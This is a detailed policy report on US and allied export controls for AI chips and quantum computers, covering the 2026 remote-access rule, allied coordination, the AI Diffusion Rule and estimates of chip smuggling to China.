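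AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is roughly its effect, but BIS still regulates the chip and not the rental. The licence requirement applies to shipping the chip, re-exporting it, or transferring it within a foreign country. US regulations define a transfer as a change in an item's end user or end use, so an operator can make one without moving anything. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later leases them to a Chinese company above the limit, the new use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

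The rule doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, because they are never exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The rule covers chips under 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, computers under 4A090 that contain such chips, and related products, software and technology. An exporter can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server. BIS normally exempts foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes this exemption does not apply here.

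In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to ask.

### How the rule measures computing power

BIS set the limit at 12 million TPP, adding up the chips that serve the customers in question. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
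|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | 576 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s. A customer with 757 H200s could do that much computing in about five months without its provider needing a licence. This is slower than on a larger cluster, which matters because AI models go out of date within months.

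Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between "linked" data centres, because BIS adds up their computing power. Linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's, and that companies comment on how BIS calculates the total.

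It also matters whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Wiley describes the test as the volume supplied to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster as the volume supplied to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H200s at one site, none of them exceeds the limit alone, but together they do, with 900 chips.

### An example: a Japanese operator and a lab in Hangzhou

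Suppose a Japanese company runs a data centre in Osaka with 4,000 H200s and leases 700 of them to an AI lab in Hangzhou. The leased chips total 11.1 million TPP, so the lease needs no licence under the new provision.

The lab then asks for another 100 chips. With 800 it would have 12.7 million TPP, so the operator must apply for a licence before giving the lab access to them, although the chips have been in Osaka all along. The operator would still need a licence if it contracted with the lab's Japanese subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. It would also need one if it went through a reseller, because the rule covers indirect access.

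Crossing the limit could also affect the operator's other business. BIS requires the licence for chips bound for a data centre that supplies significant computing to such customers. On a plain reading, this requirement covers chips ordered for Japanese customers at the same site. An extra lease of 100 chips could mean that every later shipment to the site needs a licence. The operator therefore has a strong reason to keep Chinese tenants below the limit or in a separate building.

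The lab can more easily avoid the limit by renting 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators, for a total of 3,500, since no single operator would exceed it. It would struggle to train one model across the five sites because the connections between them are slow, but it could easily use them for inference, since each site can answer different users' requests. If the lab's own software joined the sites closely enough, BIS might count them as linked, but the operators might not know about the link.

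The owner of a data centre faces stricter rules than a tenant. If the Hangzhou lab wanted to put its own H200s in a building in Osaka, it would need a licence for even one chip, and BIS would presume denial. As a tenant, it needs no licence for the first 757 chips, and BIS reviews applications for more case by case.

### Duties, existing customers and the exemption for recommenders

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This is hard when a customer is a cloud company with customers of its own. The headquarters test can also be hard to apply. Some AI companies founded in China have moved their head offices to Singapore, so the operator has to establish whether a parent company remains in China.

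Operators that were already supplying significant computing to such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a strong threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. A separate provision gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

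The legal status of older arrangements is less clear. Before November, BIS already required licences for chips that were "for" companies headquartered in China, so officials could argue that chips bought to serve a single Chinese tenant had needed a licence from the start. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

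BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it considers them a smaller threat to national security. Without the exemption, Chinese shopping and video companies might need licences to serve their foreign customers from foreign data centres. But the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model, and companies increasingly build recommenders from the same kind of neural network as language models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommenders and develops leading AI models. A data centre operator that rents chips to such a company has to rely largely on what the company says it uses them for, although switching them to model training would require a licence.

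### Reactions in Washington and the industry

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its publication. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", TechSpot reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. If McGuire is right, Commerce must process licences under a rule it resisted, which may matter a great deal when review is case by case.

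Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that before the rule came out, Nvidia was already requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. This test differs considerably from the government's. A large provider with 40 per cent of its revenue from China would pass it even if it leased 10,000 H200s to one Chinese lab. A small provider that leased its only 500 chips to the same lab would fail, though it would need no licence under the November provision. After BIS released the rule, Nvidia also warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

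Suppliers and lenders then pulled back further than the remote-access provision required. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that probably reflects the rule's separate licence requirement for chips going to those four countries and Brazil, so the total isn't an estimate of the cost of the remote-access limit alone.

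### Quantum computers in the cloud

BIS has no equivalent rule for quantum computers. The entry for these computers, reproduced in Base's *ECCN 4A906*, lists only hardware, and the related entries add only software and technology. A customer who sends a program to a quantum computer and receives measurement results gets none of these. Using a machine is not a deemed export either. The November rule covers only AI chips and related products, so the 2009 position still applies to quantum computing.

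A cloud provider could still break the rules by sharing controlled know-how, for example if its engineers explained to a Chinese customer how to make the processor. An ordinary user learns only how many qubits the processor has, how they connect and how often their gates fail, all of which makers publish.

The allied controls also omit remote use. Their quantum entries list nearly the same physical items as the American ones. In EU law, an export includes sending software or technology abroad electronically, or making it available online to someone outside the Union. Neither happens when a foreign researcher runs a program on a computer in Germany.

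Remote use matters for quantum computers because people usually use them through the cloud. IBM put a five-qubit machine online for the public in 2016, and Amazon and Microsoft now sell time on machines from several makers. A quantum computer can cost millions of dollars and needs specialists to keep it calibrated, while many researchers need it only for minutes at a time. Chinese companies also offer cloud access to foreigners. Origin Quantum, based in Hefei, opened its 72-qubit Wukong computer to users worldwide in January 2024 and has reported visitors from more than 100 countries. There are few public figures on how much time foreign customers use.

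For most machines now online, the gap makes little difference because BIS does not list the hardware. IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion computers, classifies its Forte Enterprise and Tempo systems as EAR99, the code for items that fall under US export rules but are not on the control list. Companies can ship such items to most destinations without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or to many listed buyers. IonQ has described Tempo as a 100-qubit machine, so its EAR99 classification implies that either its average C-NOT error is above 0.001 or fewer than 100 of its qubits meet BIS's definitions.

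A 100-qubit Helios would cross a control limit, so Quantinuum would need a licence to ship one to China, but it could still sell a Chinese university time on one.

### How cloud providers screen customers

Quantum cloud companies already do some screening on their own. Open Quantum, a platform that sells access to quantum computers, describes its process in *Export Compliance*. New customers must give their country and state whether they are individuals, academics or acting for an organisation. The platform checks each account against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Entity List, sanctions lists and others. An employee reviews possible matches, so software alone never refuses anyone. The company doesn't offer the service where US sanctions or export controls forbid it.

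This check catches a customer that gives the name of a listed organisation. It will usually miss a researcher from a listed laboratory who signs up as a private individual, or an affiliate with a different name. The list also does not include every company with a Chinese parent, so an operator that has to apply the November rule needs more information.

BIS asks for more information when it licenses H200 exports to China, including a list of intended remote users. Outside China, an operator with no Chinese customers above the limit doesn't have to send BIS that list under the remote-access provision, so officials depend more on the operator's own investigation.

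### Proposals and arguments

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large AI training runs by foreigners. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it. The proposal would have covered data centres in the United States, which the November rule leaves out, but it would not have stopped anyone from renting chips.

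Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 Act to remote access. BIS could then control the use of a listed item over a network as well as its shipment. It could require licences for Chinese use of chips in the United States, and for remote use of a quantum computer listed under 4A906. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

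Supporters of keeping remote access open argue that it earns money for American companies and their partners, and gives them some control that a sale doesn't. A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and roughly how heavily they use them. It can also close an account at short notice, whereas nobody can recall an H200 that is already in Shenzhen. Chinese customers turned away by foreign operators may also buy more Chinese chips.

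This is a good argument for renting instead of selling, but a weaker one for renting without limits. Closing an account doesn't recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. A company that rents out whole servers usually can't see the data or the model on them, and an operator in a third country has little reason to look closely at its best customer. BIS can also require reports as a condition of a licence, so it can monitor use under a licensing system too.

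The argument for open access is currently stronger for quantum computers than for AI chips. Customers normally submit a quantum program as a readable list of gates, so the provider can see what the machine is doing. Methods called blind quantum computing can hide the program from the provider, but commercial services don't normally offer them. Today's quantum computers also can't break encryption. Remote users learn little about how to build the hardware, which was a main concern of the 2024 controls. They do gain practice in writing quantum programs and testing error correction, which would help any country that later built a large machine of its own.

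If BIS extended its controls to quantum cloud services, it would have to base the limit mainly on the size and accuracy of the best single machine a customer can use, which the bands in 4A906 already measure. It could not simply copy the 12 million TPP limit, because 800 AI chips do about twice the work of 400, while two unconnected quantum computers don't make one larger one, however much time a customer buys on both.

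## How allied governments coordinate

A US licence requirement keeps an item from a Chinese buyer only if no other country sells the same thing, and many of the leading suppliers are in allied countries. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked out the wording of quantum computer controls with other governments, and each adopted it under its own law. For AI chips, it instead wrote the rules itself and claimed authority over chips that foreign companies make and trade abroad.

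### The blocked route through Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement has worked the same way since 1996. Government experts propose changes to the dual-use list and negotiate the wording during the year, and each December the members meet and adopt the changes that none of them opposes. Members then copy the new list into national law. Each government still decides which licences to grant, so one member can approve a sale that another has refused.

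Wassenaar works by consensus, so a single objection can stop an entry. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most of the other members banned a wide range of exports to Russia, which then had little reason to help them agree on further controls. Western officials have blamed Russia for blocking most important additions since then. Deliberations are confidential, so there is no public record of who objected to the quantum entry or when.

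The French embassy said the quantum limits came out of several years of Wassenaar talks, which suggests that the experts had largely finished the text before it stalled. That would explain why governments that acted separately, over more than a year, adopted nearly the same wording. BIS said in September 2024 that its partners had reached "broad technical agreement" on the controls, but did not name a forum.

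The deadlock also affects countries outside the arrangement. Israel is not a member, but it bases its dual-use controls on the Wassenaar list. A new entry on that list would therefore normally apply to Israeli exporters, including makers of control electronics for quantum computers, but controls that a dozen governments adopt on their own do not.

### Matching national lists

Spain acted first, and most of the others followed within a few months of each other in 2024.

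| Government | Start of quantum controls |
|---|---|
| Spain | May 2023 (adopted) |
| France | 1 March 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 1 April 2024 |
| Germany, Italy | July 2024 |
| Canada | 20 July 2024 |
| Netherlands | 2024 |
| Australia | 1 September 2024 |
| United States | 6 September 2024 |
| Japan | 8 September 2024 |
| Denmark, Finland | By 17 September 2024 |
| European Union as a whole | 15 November 2025 |

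EU members could do this separately because Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a state control items beyond the common EU list for reasons of public security. The European Commission publishes these national lists. Under Article 10, another member state can then require a licence for an item on one of them if it tells the exporter that the item may be meant for a use that threatens public security. Until November 2025, therefore, a company in Spain always needed a licence to send a listed quantum computer outside the EU, while a company in a member state without such a list needed one only if officials intervened.

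The British entry shows how closely the texts match.

| Part of the entry | US entry 4A906 | British entry |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands from 34 to 1,999 qubits, each with an error limit | Yes | Same figures |
| 2,000 qubits or more, any error | Yes | Same |
| Only fully controlled, connected and working physical qubits count | Yes | Same |
| Qubit devices and circuits | If "specially designed" for a listed computer | Same words, without the US definition |
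| Control and measurement components | If "specially designed" for a listed computer | Same words, without the US definition |
| Annealers | Excluded | Excluded |
| Sharing know-how with a foreign employee inside the country | Counts as an export | Generally does not |
| Countries for which exporters need a licence | All | All |

The numbers are identical, but "specially designed" means different things in the US and Britain. US regulations define the phrase and list cases in which a part is exempt. One such case is a part that does the same job in a product already in production and not on the control list. A company that makes laser controllers for a 50-qubit machine outside 4A906 can therefore often sell the same controller for a larger, listed machine without a 4A906 licence. British law has no such list, so the exporter has to ask officials or judge for itself.

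The other difference is in how the countries treat foreign staff. A British laboratory can normally show controlled designs to a Chinese physicist it employs without a British licence. In the United States, BIS's general licence for quantum staff allows nearly the same thing but requires annual reports.

### License Exception IEC and the eligible countries

License Exception IEC gives other governments a reason to adopt the quantum controls, because their buyers then don't have to wait for an American licence. Ward, Townsend and Lo (2024), in *Commerce Department Adopts Sweeping Changes in U.S. Export Controls*, describe it as a carrot to offset the stick of the new requirements. They also say that companies and analysts had been asking since 2022 whether the United States would continue restricting its own exporters while foreign competitors kept selling to China.

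BIS gave exporters until 5 November 2024 to comply with its controls on quantum shipments to A:1 countries. It said the delay was to let them prepare licence applications, but the delay also gave governments that had nearly finished their own rules two months to qualify.

A government qualifies for License Exception IEC only for items it controls itself, and only once BIS lists it for those items in *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

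| Item | Countries that qualify |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Low-temperature control chips | The same, without Spain |
| Parametric amplifiers | Canada, Finland, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom |
| Large refrigerators, pulse-tube coolers and wafer probers | Finland, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom |
| Enriched silicon and germanium | Finland, Italy, United Kingdom |

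Only Finland, Italy and the United Kingdom qualify for every item that the exception covers, including the chipmaking tools and metal printers in the same package. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) names Japan and the Netherlands as eligible destinations because both had restricted chipmaking tools, but the table lists Japan and not the Netherlands.

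An American company that sells a 100-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.0005 can ship it to Munich without a licence. The company needs a licence to ship it to Delft, but BIS presumes approval because the Netherlands is in A:1, a group that BIS drew from Wassenaar's membership, leaving out Russia. BIS reviews applications case by case for Singapore, which is in none of the groups A:1, D:1 and D:5. It presumes denial of applications for Shanghai.

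The gaps in the table can put American suppliers at a disadvantage. An American company that sells a large refrigerator to a laboratory in Paris needs a US licence, because France qualifies for the licence exemption on quantum computers but not on refrigerators. A Finnish company can send a similar refrigerator to the same laboratory without a licence, because most dual-use goods move freely inside the EU. BIS would almost certainly approve the American sale, but the buyer has to wait for the approval.

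BIS last changed the table on 17 September 2024, when it added Denmark and Finland and updated Japan's entries. In *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), BIS estimated that the associated changes would reduce submissions by 50. This small number is consistent with a market in which few companies export machines or parts above the limits.

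BIS regulations still cited the September 2024 table in March 2026, four months after the whole EU had adopted the controls. Twenty-one EU members, including the Netherlands, Sweden and Austria, had an equivalent quantum entry in force that month but were not listed in the table. If BIS is slow to add countries that adopt the controls it asked for, the exception gives other governments less incentive to adopt them.

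### The EU's common list and the Quantum Act

The European Commission warned in a January 2024 white paper on export controls that separate national lists could divide the EU's single market. It updated the common EU list in September 2025, effective 15 November. The update added quantum computers, their low-temperature electronics, amplifiers, refrigerators and wafer probers, along with several kinds of chipmaking equipment and metal printers. It included items that Wassenaar had not adopted because some members had blocked them. Until then, the EU had mostly used the list to copy what the international bodies had agreed.

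Under the common list, member states now control the same items. But national offices still decide on licences, so a company in Munich applies to the German authority and one in Delft to the Dutch authority.

The EU has a standing permission called EU001 that lets exporters send most listed items to a small group of partners, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Australia, without applying for each sale. South Korea isn't in the group, although it belongs to Wassenaar and the other main export-control bodies. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) asked for faster licensing of quantum exports and for EU001 to cover South Korea. Ivezic notes that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take.

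That omission weakens the general complaint, because nobody can tell whether European firms wait two weeks or six months, but the request on South Korea doesn't depend on how long firms wait. If the EU trusts South Korea's export controls enough to work with it in every major control body, it has little security reason to make companies apply for each shipment there. South Korea isn't in the American table either, so European and American sellers both face an extra step with a customer that neither government considers a threat.

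On 25 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Quantum Act. According to its *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, the act aims to commercialise European research, strengthen supply chains and prepare for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should resist quantum computers. Neither that summary nor Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026) mentions any change to export controls, because of the proposal's legal basis. The Commission prepared it under the treaty articles on industry and research, according to the European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing published five days before the proposal. The EU's export rules rest on its separate power over trade.

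The Act could still affect exports indirectly. The briefing criticises the present rules because export controls and the screening of foreign investment don't cover the same technologies. A Chinese investor might therefore be free to buy a stake in a European company whose products the investor could not import without a licence. The Commission considered an EU-wide system for monitoring quantum supply chains with the member states. Xinhua reports that the proposal would identify critical suppliers and components, which would give licensing officials better information about what is hard to replace.

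The proposal also restricts public purchasing. Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies*, writes that it shuts companies under non-EU control out of public quantum contracts. Chu (2026), in *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement*, describes a less strict draft that would admit bidders from countries that have a reciprocal partnership with the EU or have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea have signed the agreement and China hasn't, so the purchasing rule would separate partners from rivals much as the export rules do. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to approve the proposal.

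### Jurisdiction over chips made abroad

BIS has not needed allied governments to copy 3A090, because the foreign direct product rule already puts nearly all the chips in that entry under US law.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that such a rule combines two tests. The first, the product scope, covers what the item is and how it was made. The second covers its destination, user or use. For example, a Taiwanese company might build a server with B200 chips and sell it to a customer in Kuala Lumpur. The chips meet the first test because they fall under 3A090 and come from a factory that uses American tools. For AI chips, the second test now covers every destination, so the chips are under US jurisdiction even though they have never been in the United States. BIS rules have also required a licence for Malaysia since November 2026.

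The worldwide version of the second test came from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS kept it when removing most of that rule, according to Morrison Foerster. US jurisdiction has no immediate effect on a chip sold in Germany to a German company, because BIS requires no licence for that sale. It matters if the company later resells the chip to a buyer for whom BIS requires one.

Because of the headquarters test, a sale inside Germany can require a US license, and the German licensing office has no part in the decision. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that BIS created the test in November 2023 as a control on end users. The Diffusion Rule then moved most of it into a new section with worldwide requirements. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters couldn't tell whether the headquarters test still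 applied. BIS confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the test had stayed in force throughout.

Allies have fought this kind of authority before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the measures within five months. No allied government has told a chipmaker to ignore BIS in the same way. When BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company. TSMC depends far more on American tools and customers than European turbine makers did in 1982.

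### Dutch and Japanese controls on tools

Controls on chipmaking tools fall between the two approaches, because several of the leading makers are Dutch or Japanese. In January 2023 the United States reached an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries then introduced controls that did not name China. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, with simpler procedures for exports to 42 friendly countries and territories. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines.

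Washington wanted the Dutch controls to cover more machines. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over an older group of ASML's immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they had. The claim did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. On 6 September 2024, the day the US quantum rule took effect, the Dutch government announced that it would license those machines too, which moved responsibility for them from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch minister cited security reasons for the change, which also let ASML deal with its own government again.

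BIS used the same bargain on a larger scale in its December 2024 rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment. A tool can fall under the rule because of a single chip inside it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) notes that the equipment used to make that chip need not be American-built, as long as it derives from American technology. BIS exempted about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. On the same day, it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

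The exemption for chipmaking tools benefits governments that have their own controls, as License Exception IEC does for quantum items. If a government declines to adopt such controls, its laboratories have to wait for American licences for quantum items, and BIS can require its toolmakers to get American licences for their exports.

Chip controls also cost the allies far more than quantum controls do. In 2023 ASML made more than a quarter of its system sales in China, and its business there depends on which machines the Dutch government will license and which spare parts and services its engineers can supply. No quantum company sells nearly as much in China.

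### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule would have replaced the list of restricted countries with a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, and exempted 18 allies and partners through a licence exception. BIS (2025) issued the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that, for most other countries, BIS would have presumed approval until the country had received a fixed quantity of chips, then denied further applications. Embargoed countries would have kept the presumption of denial. Another exception would have allowed small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. Large cloud companies from the United States and some allied countries could have applied once for permission to build data centres around the world. The rule would also have controlled the weights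 of the most advanced closed (unpublished) AI models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Some foreign models would have come under US jurisdiction too, because they were trained on chips made with American technology.

The 18 included ten EU members, such as Germany, France and the Netherlands. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were subject to the limits on quantity, as was Switzerland. Two members of the European Commission objected on the day of publication that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The division was also awkward in practice because goods move freely between EU members. A company could have imported chips into Germany without a licence and then needed American permission to install them in Poland.

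The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of it was due to apply. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement, but Miller & Chevalier note that it left the old text in the regulations and did not enforce it. The text stayed there for another 18 months.

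BIS set worldwide license requirements for both quantum items and AI chips and then exempted partners, but it chose the partners differently. Any government could qualify for the quantum exception, License Exception IEC, by adopting the listed controls. Under the Diffusion Rule for AI chips, BIS chose the 18 exempt countries itself and published no steps by which other governments could join them. Those governments could negotiate larger chip allocations, but only individually.

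### Five countries and a separate deal for the UAE

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to listing restricted countries. Its rule required licences for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS saw a high risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored the requirements that had applied to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the Diffusion Rule. Group D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology.

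Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need the new chip licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German competitor has to apply for one. Japan and Germany both worked with Washington on quantum controls, but the chip rule treats their companies as a greater risk than American ones.

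BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion, saying it might restrict imports from them, add licence requirements, lower their status in the control system, or put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List.

The governments concerned responded cautiously. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying the details. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government also said it did not condone companies using the country to get round other countries' laws. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment in data centres. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China. Three days before the rule appeared, Malaysia had announced that it was checking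 whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported lawfully.

Malaysia had gone further than that in July 2025 by requiring a permit for exports and transfers of American AI chips through its territory. A national control on quantum computers would have earned a government a place in BIS's table, but Malaysia's permit requirement for AI chips did not keep it off the list of five. BIS may have judged that the permits weren't working, which would be a reasonable ground for acting, but the rule does not specify what Malaysia or the others would have to do to come off the list.

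The United Arab Emirates has obtained better terms through its own negotiations. In July 2026 BIS (2026) moved it from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of favoured partners, citing the two countries' military and commercial ties and the UAE's commitment to effective export controls. BIS still requires a licence for AI chips, with exceptions for named buyers. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), these buyers are government agencies, including the armed forces, and two Emirati AI companies. The companies' permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. The exceptions do not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. This arrangement is much more precise than a country-wide exemption, but there is no published rule that other governments could follow to qualify for it.

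### Speed, licensing decisions and costs

BIS filed the November 2026 chip rule for public inspection on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. The United States adopted the quantum controls about 15 months after Spain, and the whole EU had them two and a half years after Spain. Changing the quantum controls would also be slower. If BIS tightened 4A906 alone, other governments' controls would no longer be equivalent, and BIS would have to either remove those countries from the IEC table or tolerate the difference.

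Governments with matching quantum control texts can still make different licensing decisions. BIS publishes a presumption of denial for China, while Britain and the EU members assess each application under general criteria and have not publicly committed to refusing. A Chinese university that BIS turns down could apply through a supplier in another country on the list and might succeed. Wassenaar members have a procedure for telling one another about certain refusals, but governments have published no equivalent for the quantum items, though officials may well exchange the information privately.

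For AI chips, BIS decides every case, so a buyer gains nothing by switching from an American dealer to a German one. But BIS has few officials abroad and relies on governments that had no say in the rules to help it learn where chips have gone. A government can use its customs service and courts to enforce a control that it negotiated and wrote into its own law, but most allied governments have no law of their own to enforce when one local company sells an Nvidia chip to another.

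The quantum controls may also spread in a way that the chip rules can't. Taiwan bases its own list of controlled goods on the EU's, and other governments in Asia follow the EU's format closely. The EU's 2025 update could therefore bring the quantum controls to countries that never joined the original talks, through routine updates to their own law and without a threat from Washington.

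## Enforcement: finding and proving violations

AI chips are easy to hide and resell. Nvidia's H100 comes either as a card about 27 centimetres long or in groups of eight inside a server, and anyone who runs ordinary data-centre equipment can use it without Nvidia's help. A quantum computer is much harder to move secretly. The maker's engineers usually assemble it on site, spend weeks tuning it and then maintain it, partly remotely, so the maker normally knows where it is. The parts are easier to smuggle, because a laser or refrigerator for a quantum laboratory looks like one for any other physics laboratory.

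### How many AI chips reach China illegally

No government publishes a count of smuggled chips, so the estimates come from research groups. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3 per cent of the world's.

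Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The first started with the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that a quarter of smuggled computing power is detected, so it multiplied by four. It based that rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and varied it from 10 to 80 per cent, which gives multipliers from 10 down to 1.25. The median result was 530,000.

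The second method estimated sales on the black market inside China, where selling the chips is not illegal. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of plausible dealer numbers by a range of annual sales per dealer, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. The final estimate is a weighted average of the results from the two methods.

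The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and both drew on some of the same press reports. Two cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, one involving servers made by the American company Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia's staff could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may not all have gone to China, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none did.

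Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate. On 8 December 2026, however, US prosecutors alleged that defendants in the Super Micro case had also diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). If the same servers appear in both cases, the alleged total is too high. The overlap may be small, because Megaspeed's known suppliers were Nvidia and a different server maker.

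The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It calculated that these chips would provide between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year. Epoch AI's later median estimate for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips, but it is not independent confirmation because Epoch AI took much of its black-market method from CNAS.

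Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal possible smuggling without an estimate of how much goes unnoticed. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal the value of about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, since customs offices often classify the same goods differently and not every server contains a controlled chip.

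Small purchases hardly affect these totals but may matter more for military research. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers, and most of the buyers had ties to China's government and defence industry. The group also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Those shipments are a tiny part of any of the estimates above, which suggests that public records show little of the trade.

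### The main prosecutions

Most of the public cases of 2025 and 2026 involve a false buyer in Southeast Asia.

| Case | First charges | Alleged goods | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore | February 2025 | About $390 million of servers | Singapore to Malaysia |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Singapore and Malaysia |
| Four people in Florida and elsewhere | November 2025 | 400 A100s, with attempts to send H100s and H200s | Malaysia and Thailand |
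| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Shipments under a made-up brand name |
| Super Micro servers | Early 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers | A front company in Southeast Asia |
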